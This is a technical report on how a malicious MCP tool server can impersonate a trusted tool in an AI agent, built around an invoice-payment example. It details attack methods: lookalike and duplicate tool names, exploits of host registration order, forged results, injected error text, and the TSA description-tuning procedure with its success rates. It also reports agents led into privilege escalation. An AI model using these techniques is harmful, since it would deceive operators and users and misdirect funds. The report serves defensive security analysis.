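# Impersonation of Trusted Tools by Less Trusted Tool Servers in AI Agents

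## Agents with several tool servers, and what impersonation means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. It acts through tools, which may look up a record, convert a file or send money. An organisation may write some of these tools itself and get the rest from outside developers, but the model receives all their results as text. Impersonation of a trusted tool happens when output from one source is mistaken for output from another that the organisation trusts more.

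Agents usually connect to tools from many suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In the release post for the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly in wide use. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 16,000 tool servers were publicly available by August 2025. Community developers had written most of them, and there was no standard review before publication.

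### One invoice, three servers

Take a company that lets an agent pay its invoices. The agent runs inside a host, the program that holds the connections to tools and builds the text the model reads. (Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code are both MCP hosts.) At the other end of each connection is a tool server, a program that offers tools to the host and answers calls to them. This host has three:

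- the supplier register, which the company runs itself and which holds the right bank account number for every supplier;
- a document converter, which an outside firm runs on its own machines and which turns scanned invoices into text;
- a payment tool, which moves the money.

Anyone can print an account number on an invoice, so the company has instructed the agent to take account numbers only from the register.

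The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) walks through a tool call in detail. Applied to the register, it goes roughly like this:

1. The host asks each server which tools it offers. The server replies with a tool definition for each one: a name (say `find_supplier`), a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a format for the inputs. It may add a display title, icons and a few hints about the tool's behaviour. The server writes all of this itself.
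2. The host merges the definitions from all three servers into a single registry and shows it to the model. With very many tools, a host may load definitions only as the model needs them.
3. The model writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, here `find_supplier` and the supplier's name. The model cannot run anything. The host intercepts the call, works out which server offers that tool and forwards the request.
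4. The server sends back a tool result. Usually this is text, though the protocol also allows images, audio, links and structured data. The host adds it to the conversation, and the model reads on from there.

A model's context is all the text it reads when deciding what to do next. By the end of the job, it contains the company's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the result of every call so far. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool definitions are an unusual kind of software interface. Programs normally check an interface description mechanically, whereas an agent's model reads tool names and descriptions as natural language and chooses its tools and arguments accordingly.

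When no server misbehaves, the task takes three calls. The converter returns the text of the invoice, with the supplier's name and a total of €1,900. The register returns an account number ending in 4417. The model then calls the payment tool with that account number and total, and a careful host asks the user to confirm before forwarding the call. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions.

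MCP covers only the exchange of messages. Each host determines how results are arranged in the context, so two hosts can both follow the protocol fully and still present the model with the same answer from the register in quite different ways.

### Who decides which server to trust

A server's trust level is how far the agent's operator, here the company, lets that server's output decide the agent's actions. The company lets the register's output determine where the money goes, but uses the converter's output only to establish what the invoice states.

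Operators often set these levels without writing them down. They choose what to install, let some tools run without confirmation, and perhaps add a sentence to the agent's instructions, as the company did with its rule about account numbers. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, which are hints a server can attach to its tools about their behaviour, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. This is a problem for the invoice agent, because such a host trusts the converter and the register equally once the company has installed both. Only the sentence in the agent's instructions distinguishes them, and the model has to apply it.

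The protocol does not rank any server above another, and it probably could not, because all servers can use the same message types and fields, and a server's trustworthiness depends on facts outside the messages. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a threat catalogue from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, names three factors: who wrote the server's code, where it runs and what it can reach. A converter that one firm built and trusts may be unknown to another firm.

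The specification requires hosts to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from "trusted servers", but each host decides which servers those are. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a host could do with a hint it had no reason to believe. According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers compromised by treating every annotation as a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it.

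As of March 2026, there were several proposals to add something like a trust field to the protocol, including one for a `trustedHint` and a draft on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. These may well help hosts that already know whom they are dealing with. But a dishonest server can lie in any field it fills in itself, so the host still has to rank the servers by trust.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers acknowledge in the draft specification's overview that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and they ask developers to build the consent and access controls. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July revision as moving still more of the responsibility onto developers and platform operators. Much of this responsibility falls on the host, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues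 regard as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. They mapped existing defences onto the parts of an MCP system and found persistent gaps in some parts, including the host.

### Impersonation and its three victims

Now suppose the converter's operator is dishonest and wants the payment to go to an account ending in 9082. Putting that number in the converted invoice won't work if the agent follows the company's rule, because the number would come from the converter. The operator must convince the agent that the number came from the register.

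This is impersonation, in which the host, the model or the user treats one server's output as that of a more trusted tool. The definition specifies a more trusted tool because the converter would gain no influence over account numbers by passing itself off as another document converter.

If the converter and the register both offer a tool named `find_supplier`, a host that looks up tools by name alone may send calls meant for the register to the converter. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an accidental case. Two servers, one for GitHub and one for the note-taking program Obsidian, each offered a tool named `get_file_contents`, and calls meant for Obsidian went to GitHub. The user who reported it noticed because GitHub's tool required an input that the call did not contain. A deliberate copy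 would presumably accept the same inputs as the original, so no such error would reveal it.

The model can mistake one server for another even when the host has routed every call correctly. The converter's result might contain a passage written like an answer from the register, which the model then takes for a real one. A server's name alone may also mislead the model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hostile server named `official-paypal-server` alongside the genuine `paypal-mcp-server`. A model that sees both names may infer that the one with "official" in it is genuine.

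The user sees only what the host displays. A confirmation window might show a familiar title and icon, or a remark from the agent that the account matches the supplier register. In the second case, the model has already accepted the forgery and is repeating it, so the human check adds little. The window may also not show the whole call. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a long run of spaces pushed stolen data off the edge of Cursor's approval window. That demonstration involved no impersonation, but a user who cannot see the whole call will find it hard to judge where its contents came from.

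### What the attacker controls

The attacker fully controls one connected server and has no control over the host, the model or the other servers. For the invoice agent, the attacker is the converter's operator.

An operator with full control of a server writes the converter's definitions and all its results, and can behave well for months before changing either. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. The Invariant Labs demonstration with the run of spaces also relied on a later change. As Willison recounts, the attacker's server offered a harmless fact-of-the-day tool and later swapped its definition for a malicious one. A server can also answer a call by requesting more input from the user, which gives the operator a chance to show the user text it has written.

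Servers can also use sampling to ask the host to run a prompt on the model. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) checked three hosts and found that none visibly distinguished these prompts from ones the user had typed. The July 2026 revision deprecates sampling, but it will keep working for at least twelve months.

Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The converter's operator therefore receives the invoice and whatever arguments the model sends with it, but not the register's real answers. To forge one, the operator has to guess the format or learn it elsewhere, which is easier than it sounds. If the register is a commercial product, its output format may be public. The model also writes the arguments and can include more in them than the converter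 needs. The specification recommends that hosts show inputs to the user before a call, partly to catch such leaks.

Published attacker models are similar to this one but not identical. Maloyan and Namiot also give the attacker one server among several and no access to the host's code or the model's weights, but they let the attacker plant text in web pages and documents that honest servers fetch. Zhao and colleagues assume a malicious developer who follows the protocol while every other party is honest, and they include damage to the user's own machine among the attacker's goals. In one of their examples, the server's installation settings give it access to the host computer's entire file system. An attacker with that much access could probably rewrite the host's code directly and would not need to impersonate another tool. Impersonation matters when the server is confined or runs on someone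 else's computer, as the converter does.

Getting a hostile server connected seems fairly easy. Of 127 installation guides that Maloyan and Namiot surveyed, 73% told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address with no integrity check. In their tests of one hostile server's influence, attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time with two servers connected and 78.3% with five. These percentages are out of date, since the models were from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). They also combine many kinds of attack, with no separate rate for impersonation. It is still plausible that attacks succeed more often with more servers connected, since each extra server gives a hostile one another tool to misuse or imitate.

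### Attacks that look similar

Three other attacks could cost the company the same money. An attacker could inject an instruction without attributing it to the register or any other source, such as a line in the converted invoice telling the agent to pay the account ending in 9082. The converter could supply false data under its own name, such as a total of €9,100 for an invoice of €1,900. An intruder could also take over the trusted server and change the register's records, so that the answer 9082 really did come from the register.

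The takeover is the easiest to distinguish from impersonation, because even a perfect record of where each result came from would not help against it. The other two can overlap with impersonation in practice, since a forged answer from the register may well contain an instruction too.

Published catalogues classify these attacks differently, and their terms can mislead. The Coalition for Secure AI uses "identity spoofing" for an attacker who poses as a legitimate client or agent to deceive a server, the reverse of a server deceiving an agent. Its nearest entry is "typosquatting/confusion attacks", where a server or tool has a name or description close to a legitimate one. Zhao and colleagues list "tool impersonation" under attacks on a tool's metadata and "disinformation" under attacks on its output. A fake register answer inside the converter's result fits neither entry well, because it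 arrives as output but works by making the model mistake who sent it.

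## Where the origin of a tool result is recorded and where it is lost

Information about which server sent a tool result is gradually lost as the result is passed along. When the register's answer, with its account number ending in 4417, reaches the host, the host can tell for certain which server sent it. When the model reads the same answer, it mostly has to infer the origin from the text. After the answer has been summarized once, there may be no record of its origin left.

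### The connection and the request number

A host keeps a separate client for each server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a third-party summary of the protocol, describes each client as a connection object with its own dedicated channel. If the server runs on another machine, the channel is ordinary web traffic to an address in the host's settings. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the host to send each request separately and the server to reply in the response to that request. Anything the host receives when it contacts the register's address therefore came from that address, and the converter cannot add anything to it.

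Every request also carries an ID. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* requires the host's client to choose an ID that differs from that of any other request still waiting for an answer, and requires the server to repeat it in the answer. This matters most for a server that the host starts on the same machine, because many requests and answers can share one channel and the ID matches each answer to its request.

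The ID doesn't prove which server sent a result, though. It is often a simple count, and each server has its own client, so the register and the converter could both be answering a request numbered 7. Repeating the right number shows only that a server received the request. The host needs both the connection and the number to match a result to the server and request it came from.

The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol made this bookkeeping easier because almost everything a server sends is now a reply to a request from the host. Under earlier versions of the current web transport, a remote server could send its own requests to the host while a stream was open. The protocol now forbids this, so a server that needs something from the user or the model has to include the request in a result. Notices that a tool list has changed still arrive on a long-lived stream, but the host opens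 that stream, and each notice carries its subscription's ID.

The host can tell from the connection which address replied, but not where that server got its material. If the register's records include a free-text note that suppliers fill in themselves, the host receives that note as register output. Origin is also lost when a gateway product puts many tools behind a single MCP address, as some do, because a host that connects only to the gateway sees one origin for all of them. If the company's register and converter both sat behind such a gateway, the host would depend on the gateway to keep them apart.

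### What the server writes about itself

A tool result contains `content` for text and other media, an error flag, `_meta` for additional information, and optionally `structuredContent` for data in a fixed format. The server fills in all of these fields, so any statement of origin in them is self-reported.

Since the July revision of Model Context Protocol, servers should put their name and version into the `_meta` of every result, under a key called `serverInfo`. Previously, a server gave its name once, in an opening handshake where it and the host exchanged versions and capabilities. The revision removed the handshake along with protocol-level sessions, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* sets out, so there is no longer a single point at which a server identifies itself. According to the release post from the maintainers of Model Context Protocol (2026), the change was made because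 developers wanted more reliable and scalable servers, and any copy of a server can now answer any request without knowing what came before.

A name on every result is not a reliable way to tell the register from the converter. The Model Context Protocol specification states that `serverInfo` and its counterpart for clients "are self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol". They are meant for display, logging and debugging, and software "SHOULD NOT" change its behaviour because of them or rely on them for security decisions. A separate note on the specification's tools page adds that server names may not be unique, so hosts shouldn't use them to tell apart two tools with the same name either.

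A server can easily misidentify itself in this field. The official TypeScript software kit fills the field in automatically, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a value supplied by the server's own code takes precedence. The converter's operator could write the register's name there and every message would still be valid. A server can also leave the field out. The kit then treats the server as anonymous, the connection works as normal, and the kit stores cached answers under a key specific to that connection.

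The new revision is no less trustworthy than the old one, since the name in the old handshake was self-reported too. The danger is probably that someone writing a host will take a name repeated on every result as evidence of the result's origin. Results on many connections won't include the name for a while, because clients built with the TypeScript kit keep using the 2025 protocol unless a developer opts in to the new one.

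Before sessions were dropped, a server could keep the state of a job, such as a half-filled shopping basket, under a session number that the model never saw. Now a server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, a short identifier that the model copies into the next call. The maintainers found that this works better because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. However, the model's context now carries the link between a handle and the server that issued it as ordinary text.

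Suppose the company's register and payment tool used such handles for supplier records. A converter that had learned a second supplier's handle could put it in its output in place of the correct one, and only the model could detect the swap. Model Context Protocol advises servers to check on every call that the caller may use the handle. This check stops one customer from using another's basket, but it would miss the swap because the company is entitled to pay both suppliers.

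### What the host records and what it passes on

When the answer arrives, the host can store the connection it came on, the call it answers, the time and the full contents. A host-assigned label is a statement of origin that the host derives from the connection. The converter can't alter this label, because the host makes it without using anything the converter sends.

However, a record stored in the host may contain information the host didn't assign. *Record Class McpConnectionInfo*, by Gopinathan and Tzolov, documents the record type for connections in Spring AI, a framework for building such programs in Java. Two of its three parts describe the client, and the third holds whatever the server sent during the opening handshake. A developer who takes the server's name from that third part gets a name the server reported for itself, even though the host stores it.

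Prefixes need the same care. The specification recommends that a host merging tools from several servers distinguish them, for instance by putting a server identifier before each tool name. The prefix is host-assigned if the company's administrator typed `register` into the host's settings, but the server chose it if the host copied it from `serverInfo`.

The host then has to turn the result into something the model can read. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of source code last updated in June 2026, compared how 19 open-source clients do this. Ten passed on only the `content` field, four preferred `structuredContent`, four passed on both, and one normally passed on both but had a fallback for empty `content`. At least three of those that passed on both, including Google's agent kit for Python, did so by converting the whole result object to text.

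A whole result object includes `_meta`. The survey predates the July revision, but a host that still passes the whole object to the model would presumably include the server's `serverInfo`. The model would then receive the label that the specification warns against relying on, but not the host's record of the connection.

Closed-source programs also differ in which field they use. A user who tested four of them around the start of August 2026 reported, in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, that Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps preferred the structured field, while the code editor Cursor lost results that contained only that field. Servers are supposed to put the same data in both fields, but a malicious one could put 4417 in `content` and 9082 in `structuredContent`. If a host displayed or logged one field and gave the model the other,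 anyone reviewing the payment would see a different number from the one the model received.

Most servers give the host little structure to preserve anyway. The companion survey of 22 popular servers found that 19 sent only `content`, either as prose or as structured data converted to a string. So the register's answer is likely to reach the host in the same form as the converter's invoice text.

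### What reaches the model

A host usually reaches its model through the provider's programming interface, which accepts a list of messages. Each message has a role that identifies the type of sender (system, user, assistant or tool). When the model calls a tool, the interface attaches a call identifier, which the host must include when it returns the result. This identifier is separate from MCP's request number, and only the host has the mapping between the two.

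The large providers attach somewhat different information to a result, going by the formats they documented in 2025:

- Anthropic's interface puts the result in a block with the call identifier, the content and an optional error flag. The block sits inside a message with the user role and does not repeat the tool's name.
- OpenAI's interfaces give tool results a type of their own, which is a tool role in the older Chat Completions interface and a separate kind of item in the newer Responses interface. They also use the call identifier and leave out the name.
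- Google's Gemini interface requires the function's name on the result and makes the identifier optional.

None of these ordinary formats has a field for the server. OpenAI and Anthropic can also connect to MCP servers on the developer's behalf, and their records of those calls include a server name, which the developer chose when setting up the connection. This name is a host-assigned label, with the provider acting as host. But the record returned to the developer doesn't show whether the model receives the label.

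The provider's software still has to join the messages into one stream of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It separates the messages with special tokens, markers that only this formatting step can produce. Providers don't generally publish the full layout for their hosted models, but OpenAI published one, called Harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In Harmony, a tool's result begins with the tool's name, where the role would otherwise go.

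So some record of origin survives into the token stream. The converter can't forge the special tokens around its own result or change the call identifier, but it controls all the text in between. It also chose the names of its own tools, so even a name that the host places in the correct field is text the server wrote, unless the host added a prefix.

Consider what the company's rule, that account numbers must come from the register, now asks of the model. In a format without tool names on results, the model has to go from the result's identifier back to the earlier call, from the call to the name `find_supplier`, and from that name to a server. The last step may be impossible, because nothing in `find_supplier` mentions the register. The model could get it right most of the time simply because the text looks like a register answer, but a forger can supply the look. (How much weight models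 give to roles in practice is an empirical matter of its own.)

The host can identify the origin of a tool result from the connection it arrived on, without reading the result. The model can infer the origin only from text, some of which the attacker may have written.

### When code carries results between tools

So far, every result has passed through the model's context. In an increasingly common design, the model instead writes a program that calls the tools as functions. The program runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and only its final output goes back to the model. For the invoice, the program would fetch the text from the converter, pick out the supplier's name, call the register and pass the account number to the payment tool.

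*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on tasks from ten MCP servers, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The code design finished most tasks in a single run, while step-by-step calling often needed dozens of turns. It also used fewer tokens and less time, which gives hosts a good reason to switch to it. Quality was about the same, except on some tasks across three servers where the program missed a condition and a step-by-step agent might have recovered.

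After the switch, the program's code shows where each value comes from. If the program passes the register function's return value to the payment function, a fake register answer inside the converter's text is harmless, because it stays in the variable that holds the invoice. This works only while the program can do the extraction without the model. Scanned invoices are messy, and if the program prints the converter's text for the model to interpret, the forgery is back in the model's context.

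The origin of a value can be lost in the program's final output. If the program prints an account number beside a total, the model receives both as one result from one tool, the code runner. The model's conversation never contained separate call identifiers for the converter and the register, so it can trace the number back only by rereading the program.

Felendler and colleagues also built four attacks against a test database server, altering only the component that the attacker would control in each. In one, a tool that was supposed to return Emma's passkey returned somebody else's. The agent's program put the key into a database query and reported the other person's doors as Emma's. The code was correct, and the only error was in the data passed between tools. This wasn't impersonation, because the tool returned the false data under its own name. A step-by-step agent probably wouldn't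 have done better, since a wrong passkey looks much like a right one. But when a program passes the data, the model loses the chance to catch a value that does look wrong, such as an account in an unexpected country.

Error messages are the bigger worry for impersonation. When a program fails, the host usually returns the error text word for word so that the model can fix the program. In another of the four attacks, a tool returned a valid answer and then raised an error containing an instruction to create an administrator account. The text entered the model's context when it rewrote the program, and Felendler and colleagues trace how this led to privilege escalation. An error written by the converter would arrive the same way and look like a report from the sandbox, which the model has more reason to trust than a document converter.

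The attacks were tested only on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, in scenarios built by hand because no benchmark for this design existed. The attack routes come from the architecture, so they should still be open, but this work doesn't show how often a current model would follow such an instruction.

Calling tools from code also gives the host a second path on which it must handle results correctly. *Structured Content vs Content* reports that the clients goose and Codex each handled results differently in conversation and in code. A label that a developer adds to results in conversation may not appear on results in code.

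### Summaries, saved memory and hand-offs

When a long job outgrows the context, hosts commonly have the model summarise the conversation so far and continue from the summary. The summary is the model's own prose, without the special tokens, roles and call identifiers that surrounded the original results. It might say that the supplier's account ends in 4417 and that the register confirmed it. If the model had accepted a forged result, that sentence would contain 9082 instead and otherwise read the same.

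This makes a successful impersonation hard to undo, because the false attribution has moved from a tool result, which the model might have doubted, into what looks like the agent's own notes. Saved memory can carry it into later jobs. An agent that stores the account number for next month will start that job with no result from any server to compare it against, unless it queries the register again.

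The origin of a tool result is also lost between programs when one agent hands the result to another. The second agent's host can correctly record that the message came from the first agent, but that record doesn't show whether the number in it came from the register or the converter. If a different organisation runs the second agent, that organisation probably can't see the first host's logs.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing an agent's run and distinguishes two kinds of record. The first links a conclusion to the evidence that supports it. The second covers everything that influenced the run, whether or not it justified anything. As the survey points out, a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. In the invoice example, the first record would show whether the register's real answer contains the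 account number in the payment. The second would show that the model had also read the converter's text before it chose the number. A host would need both records to investigate a wrong payment.

Few systems seem to offer that. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to final action, and little reporting of records protected against tampering. They curated the catalogue by following citations from fifteen starting works, so suitable systems may exist outside it. The text of a summary doesn't reliably show which results the model had read before writing it, but a host could in principle record them and attach that record to the summary.

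For the register's answer, the whole path looks like this:

| Step | Who can tell the origin | Form of the record | Can a server alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Host | The address it contacted, or the local program it started | No, but a gateway can hide the servers behind it |
| Request number | Host, together with the connection | A number the client chose and the answer repeats | Only by sending an answer that matches no request |
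| Result and metadata | Nobody, from the result alone | `serverInfo` and other text | Yes, all of it |
| Host's internal record | Host | An entry linking connection, call and result | No, except for parts the host copied from the server |
| Provider's message format | Host; the model in part | Call identifier, role, sometimes the tool's name | Not the identifier or role; the server chose the tool's name unless the host added a prefix |
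| Stream of tokens | Model, by inference | Special tokens around the result | Not the special tokens, but all the text between them |
| Results passed by code | The program in the sandbox | The function that returned each value | Not the link to the function, but the values and error texts |
| Summary, memory or hand-off | Usually nobody, unless the host kept a note | Prose by the model | Indirectly, by misleading the model that writes it |

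## Using a trusted tool's name, title or icon

The simplest way for the converter to answer in the register's place is to receive the call meant for the register. The host sends the call to the converter, gets a reply on the converter's connection and correctly logs the converter as the source. But the call uses the name `find_supplier`, so the model will take the answer for the register's, as will anyone who skims the log. The converter can return the account ending in 9082 as an ordinary result, without forging anything inside it.

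For this to work, the converter must offer a supplier lookup alongside the document conversion that the company installed it for. The model may then call this lookup instead of the register's tool if the two have the same or similar names, or if the lookup's description makes the model pick it.

### Identical and lookalike names

Nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) stops two servers from using the same tool name. Under its naming rules, each server should keep names unique among its own tools, limit them to 128 characters and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. For names that clash across servers, MCP only has a note recommending a prefix or something similar. The naming rules in the November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) had the same character set but no such note. All of these rules are worded as "SHOULD", so a host can ignore duplicates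 without breaking a hard requirement.

The character rules seem to have been written to prevent parsing problems rather than deception. Model Context Protocol's *specify format for tool names*, an early proposal for them, argued that spaces and commas cause ambiguity and that its pattern matched what major clients such as VS Code and Claude already used. If the host enforces them, the rules block the old trick of swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks the same, but they still allow a capital I in place of a lower-case L. Names are case-sensitive, so a host would treat `find_suppIier` and `find_supplier` as separate tools, and a person might well miss the difference.

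A model processes tokens rather than letter shapes, so a name that means the same as a trusted tool's name is probably more dangerous than one that only looks like it. For example, `lookup_supplier` breaks no naming rule and doesn't duplicate another tool's name, but it fits the task of finding a supplier's account number about as well as the trusted `find_supplier` does.

Writers on MCP security often call this "tool shadowing", but they also use the term for a different attack. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a malicious server that registers a legitimate tool's name, so that the host may call the wrong tool. In the same paragraph, the paper also applies it to a tool whose description sets rules for how the model should use other tools, in which case the call still goes to the genuine server. Giving every tool a unique name prevents the first attack but not the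 second, so a product that claims to prevent tool shadowing may cover only one of them.

### What the host does with a duplicate

Suppose the converter offers an exact copy of the register's tool, with the same name and inputs. The outcome depends on how the host merges the two tool lists.

| Host policy | What the model sees | Which server answers |
|---|---|---|
| First registered wins | One `find_supplier`, with the description from the server that the host listed first | That server |
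| Last registered wins | One `find_supplier`, with the description from the server that the host listed last | That server, until another one registers the name again |
| Refuse duplicates | No `find_supplier`, or an agent that won't start | Neither |
| Host-chosen prefix | `register_find_supplier` and `converter_find_supplier` | Whichever the model calls |

When the host keeps the first tool registered under a name, the order in which servers connect determines which account the agent pays. If the host lists the register's tools first, it discards the converter's copy and the agent pays the account ending in 4417. If it lists the converter's first, it discards the register's tool, leaving no sign of it in the model's context, and the agent pays the account ending in 9082. The order might come from the settings file or from alphabetical sorting, which would put a converter ahead of a register.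 A host that contacts all its servers at once may register tools as each list arrives, and would then keep the copy from whichever server responds first.

If a programmer stores tools in a dictionary under their names, the last one registered wins, because each new entry overwrites any earlier one with the same name. The converter's operator can arrange for its version to be last. A server can notify the host at any time that its tool list has changed, and the host will then normally fetch the list again. Each list also carries a `ttlMs` value, added to Model Context Protocol in July 2026, which is the server's suggested limit on how long the host keeps its copy. If the converter's server sets a very short time, a host that registers tools again on every fetch will keep overwriting the other version with the converter's. The operator can also leave the lookup out of the list until the company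 has finished testing. And since a list may vary with the credentials on the request, a reviewer with a test account might never see the extra tool.

A host can make things worse by showing the model one server's definition and sending the call to another server. This seems to have happened in the mix-up between GitHub and Obsidian in Cursor, since the failed call had presumably followed Obsidian's definition. If the converter deliberately copied the register's tool, the model would read the register's genuine description, choose the tool for good reasons and still get its answer from the converter.

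Refusing duplicates keeps the money safe, but it lets the converter block all the company's payments by adding a single tool. Someone then has to clear the error, and under time pressure they might switch off the wrong lookup. Some hosts might refuse only the later duplicate, which amounts to a "first registered wins" rule with a warning.

With prefixes, the host puts its own name for the server in front of each tool name and removes it before forwarding the call. Both tools stay available. If the model follows the company's rule about account numbers, it calls `register_find_supplier` and gets 4417. If it calls the other tool, it gets 9082, but the word `converter` appears in the call and in the log. Prefixing is the only policy in the table that puts something in the tool's name that the model could use to apply the rule.

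Widely used frameworks have taken all of these approaches. Going by their documentation and code in 2025, which may have changed since:

- Vercel's AI SDK let developers merge tool sets as ordinary JavaScript objects, and its documentation warned that a later set overrides tools of the same name in an earlier one.
- OpenAI's Agents SDK raised an error when two MCP servers offered the same tool name.
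- Google's Gemini CLI let the first server keep the plain name and added a server prefix to later duplicates.
- Anthropic's Claude Code put `mcp__`, the server's name and another double underscore before every MCP tool.

Under the Gemini CLI approach, if the invoice agent's converter registered first, its tool would keep the plain name `find_supplier` and the register's tool would get the prefix, so the impostor would look like the standard version. *The Research*, a page on a personal website about tool collisions, rates Claude Code's scheme as the most robust in use, but points out that the model still has to choose between similar tools.

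### Descriptions tuned to win the call

Even when tools have unique names, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions, which the servers write. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) presents an automated method for writing descriptions that get the attacker's tool chosen over the one it imitates. The attacker can't see the target agent, its instructions or its users' requests. They pick a public tool to imitate, tune a competing description offline against a stand-in agent, and publish the finished tool in an open catalogue, from which someone still has to install it.

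In formal terms, the attacker looks for the description *d* that maximises the share of requests for which the model selects the tool described by *d*, while *d* stays within some small distance η of the original description. Nobody can solve this with the usual gradient methods, since text comes in discrete pieces and the attacker learns only which tool the agent picked. Dai and colleagues therefore let a language model do the searching. The procedure, which they call TSA, goes like this:

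1. A small model, Qwen3-8B, writes ten variants of the genuine tool's description. Eight of them get an extra sentence that urges the reader to choose the tool.
2. The stand-in agent, Llama-3.3-70B, receives a request, the genuine tool, the malicious tool with one of the variants, and several unrelated tools.
3. The program records whether the agent chose the genuine tool, the malicious one, an unrelated one or none. It also scores the variant's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Fluent text scores low.
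4. The small model rewrites the variants. It gets the outcomes and scores, along with examples of earlier descriptions that won and lost.
5. After a success, the program asks for small edits. After a run of failures, it asks for bolder ones.
6. The search stops after several successes in a row, or after 300 rounds at most, and the program keeps the winning description with the lowest perplexity.

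Tuning took about four and a half minutes per tool on average. The finished descriptions mostly read like mild advertising. They describe accurately what the tool does and add a remark about its reliability or precision. The program never enforces the distance η. It uses perplexity instead, which measures how natural a description sounds, not how close it stays to the original.

Dai and colleagues ran the attack on three benchmarks. MetaTool has 199 tools, mostly from OpenAI's old plugin store. The team built TSABench from 144 tools on the official list of MCP servers; GPT-4o wrote the requests and people checked them. MCP-Atlas has 220 tools from 36 real servers, and each task needs three to six tool calls. They counted an attack as successful when the agent chose the malicious tool over the genuine one.

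With ten tools available, TSA succeeded against the stand-in model 88.65% of the time on TSABench and 87.94% on MetaTool. On the longer tasks it reached 82.5% on MetaTool and 80.1% on MCP-Atlas. The highest figure, 92.13%, was on TSABench against GPT-5, which was not used in the tuning. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, but the attack also succeeded 75.18% of the time on both benchmarks against Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model tested, so using a newer model doesn't seem to remove the problem.

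The comparison with four earlier attacks shows why the wording matters:

| Attack | Average success on four unseen models | Highest rate from any of five detectors (TSABench) | Average rank for suspicion (1 = most suspicious, 6 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag that marks the description as important | 47.60% | 100% | 2.57 |
| GAPMA, which rewrites in an advertising style | 39.27% | 0.1% | 3.90 |
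| AMA, which keeps the rewrites that agents select most often | 64.72% | 2.12% | 3.81 |
| ToolHijacker, which adds a tuned order to choose the tool | 67.73% | 85.3% | 2.68 |
| TSA | 81.91% | 4.25% | 4.00 |
| Genuine description | – | – | 4.03 |

Three of the five detectors (MCP-Scanner, MCP-Shield and MCP-Guard) combine keyword rules with other methods. They caught every description with the tag but, on TSABench, none of TSA's. The fourth, a prompt instructing a model to look for suspicious intent, produced the 4.25%. The fifth, a general model-based check for injected instructions, caught most of ToolHijacker's descriptions and none of TSA's. On MetaTool, the best result against TSA was 6.36%, from MCP-Guard. These low rates aren't very surprising, because a TSA description contains no order to the model and no false statement about what the tool does. Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate,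 a general prompt-injection detector, but dropped it because it flagged every genuine description as well.

The fifth detector's 0% detection rate in the main results doesn't fit the listed settings. Those settings stop the search after three successes in a row, but a separate test found that descriptions from searches this short set off the detector 54% of the time, and that stopping after seven in a row worked best. The 0% presumably comes from longer searches, so an attacker who stops the search early would be easier to catch.

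Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people online for a user study and had five of them rank each of 20 sets of descriptions by how suspicious they seemed. Each set held the genuine description and one from every attack. Only the tagged descriptions and ToolHijacker's ranked as significantly more suspicious than the genuine ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that people can't tell TSA's descriptions from real ones. That is plausible given the nearly identical averages, but with so few raters, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence on its own. The raters also saw only the descriptions, whereas a real user might know which company runs which server, or might not read the description at all.

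These results may not fully carry over to the invoice agent. The agent in the experiments had instructions to choose an appropriate tool, but not to prefer one source over another. The company's agent has a rule that account numbers come from the register. If the model can tell which tool belongs to the register, it might choose that tool even when a rival has a well-written description, though the study doesn't test this. But if the names are only `find_supplier` and `lookup_supplier`, the model can't tell which tool the rule refers to and will probably choose the one with the better description.

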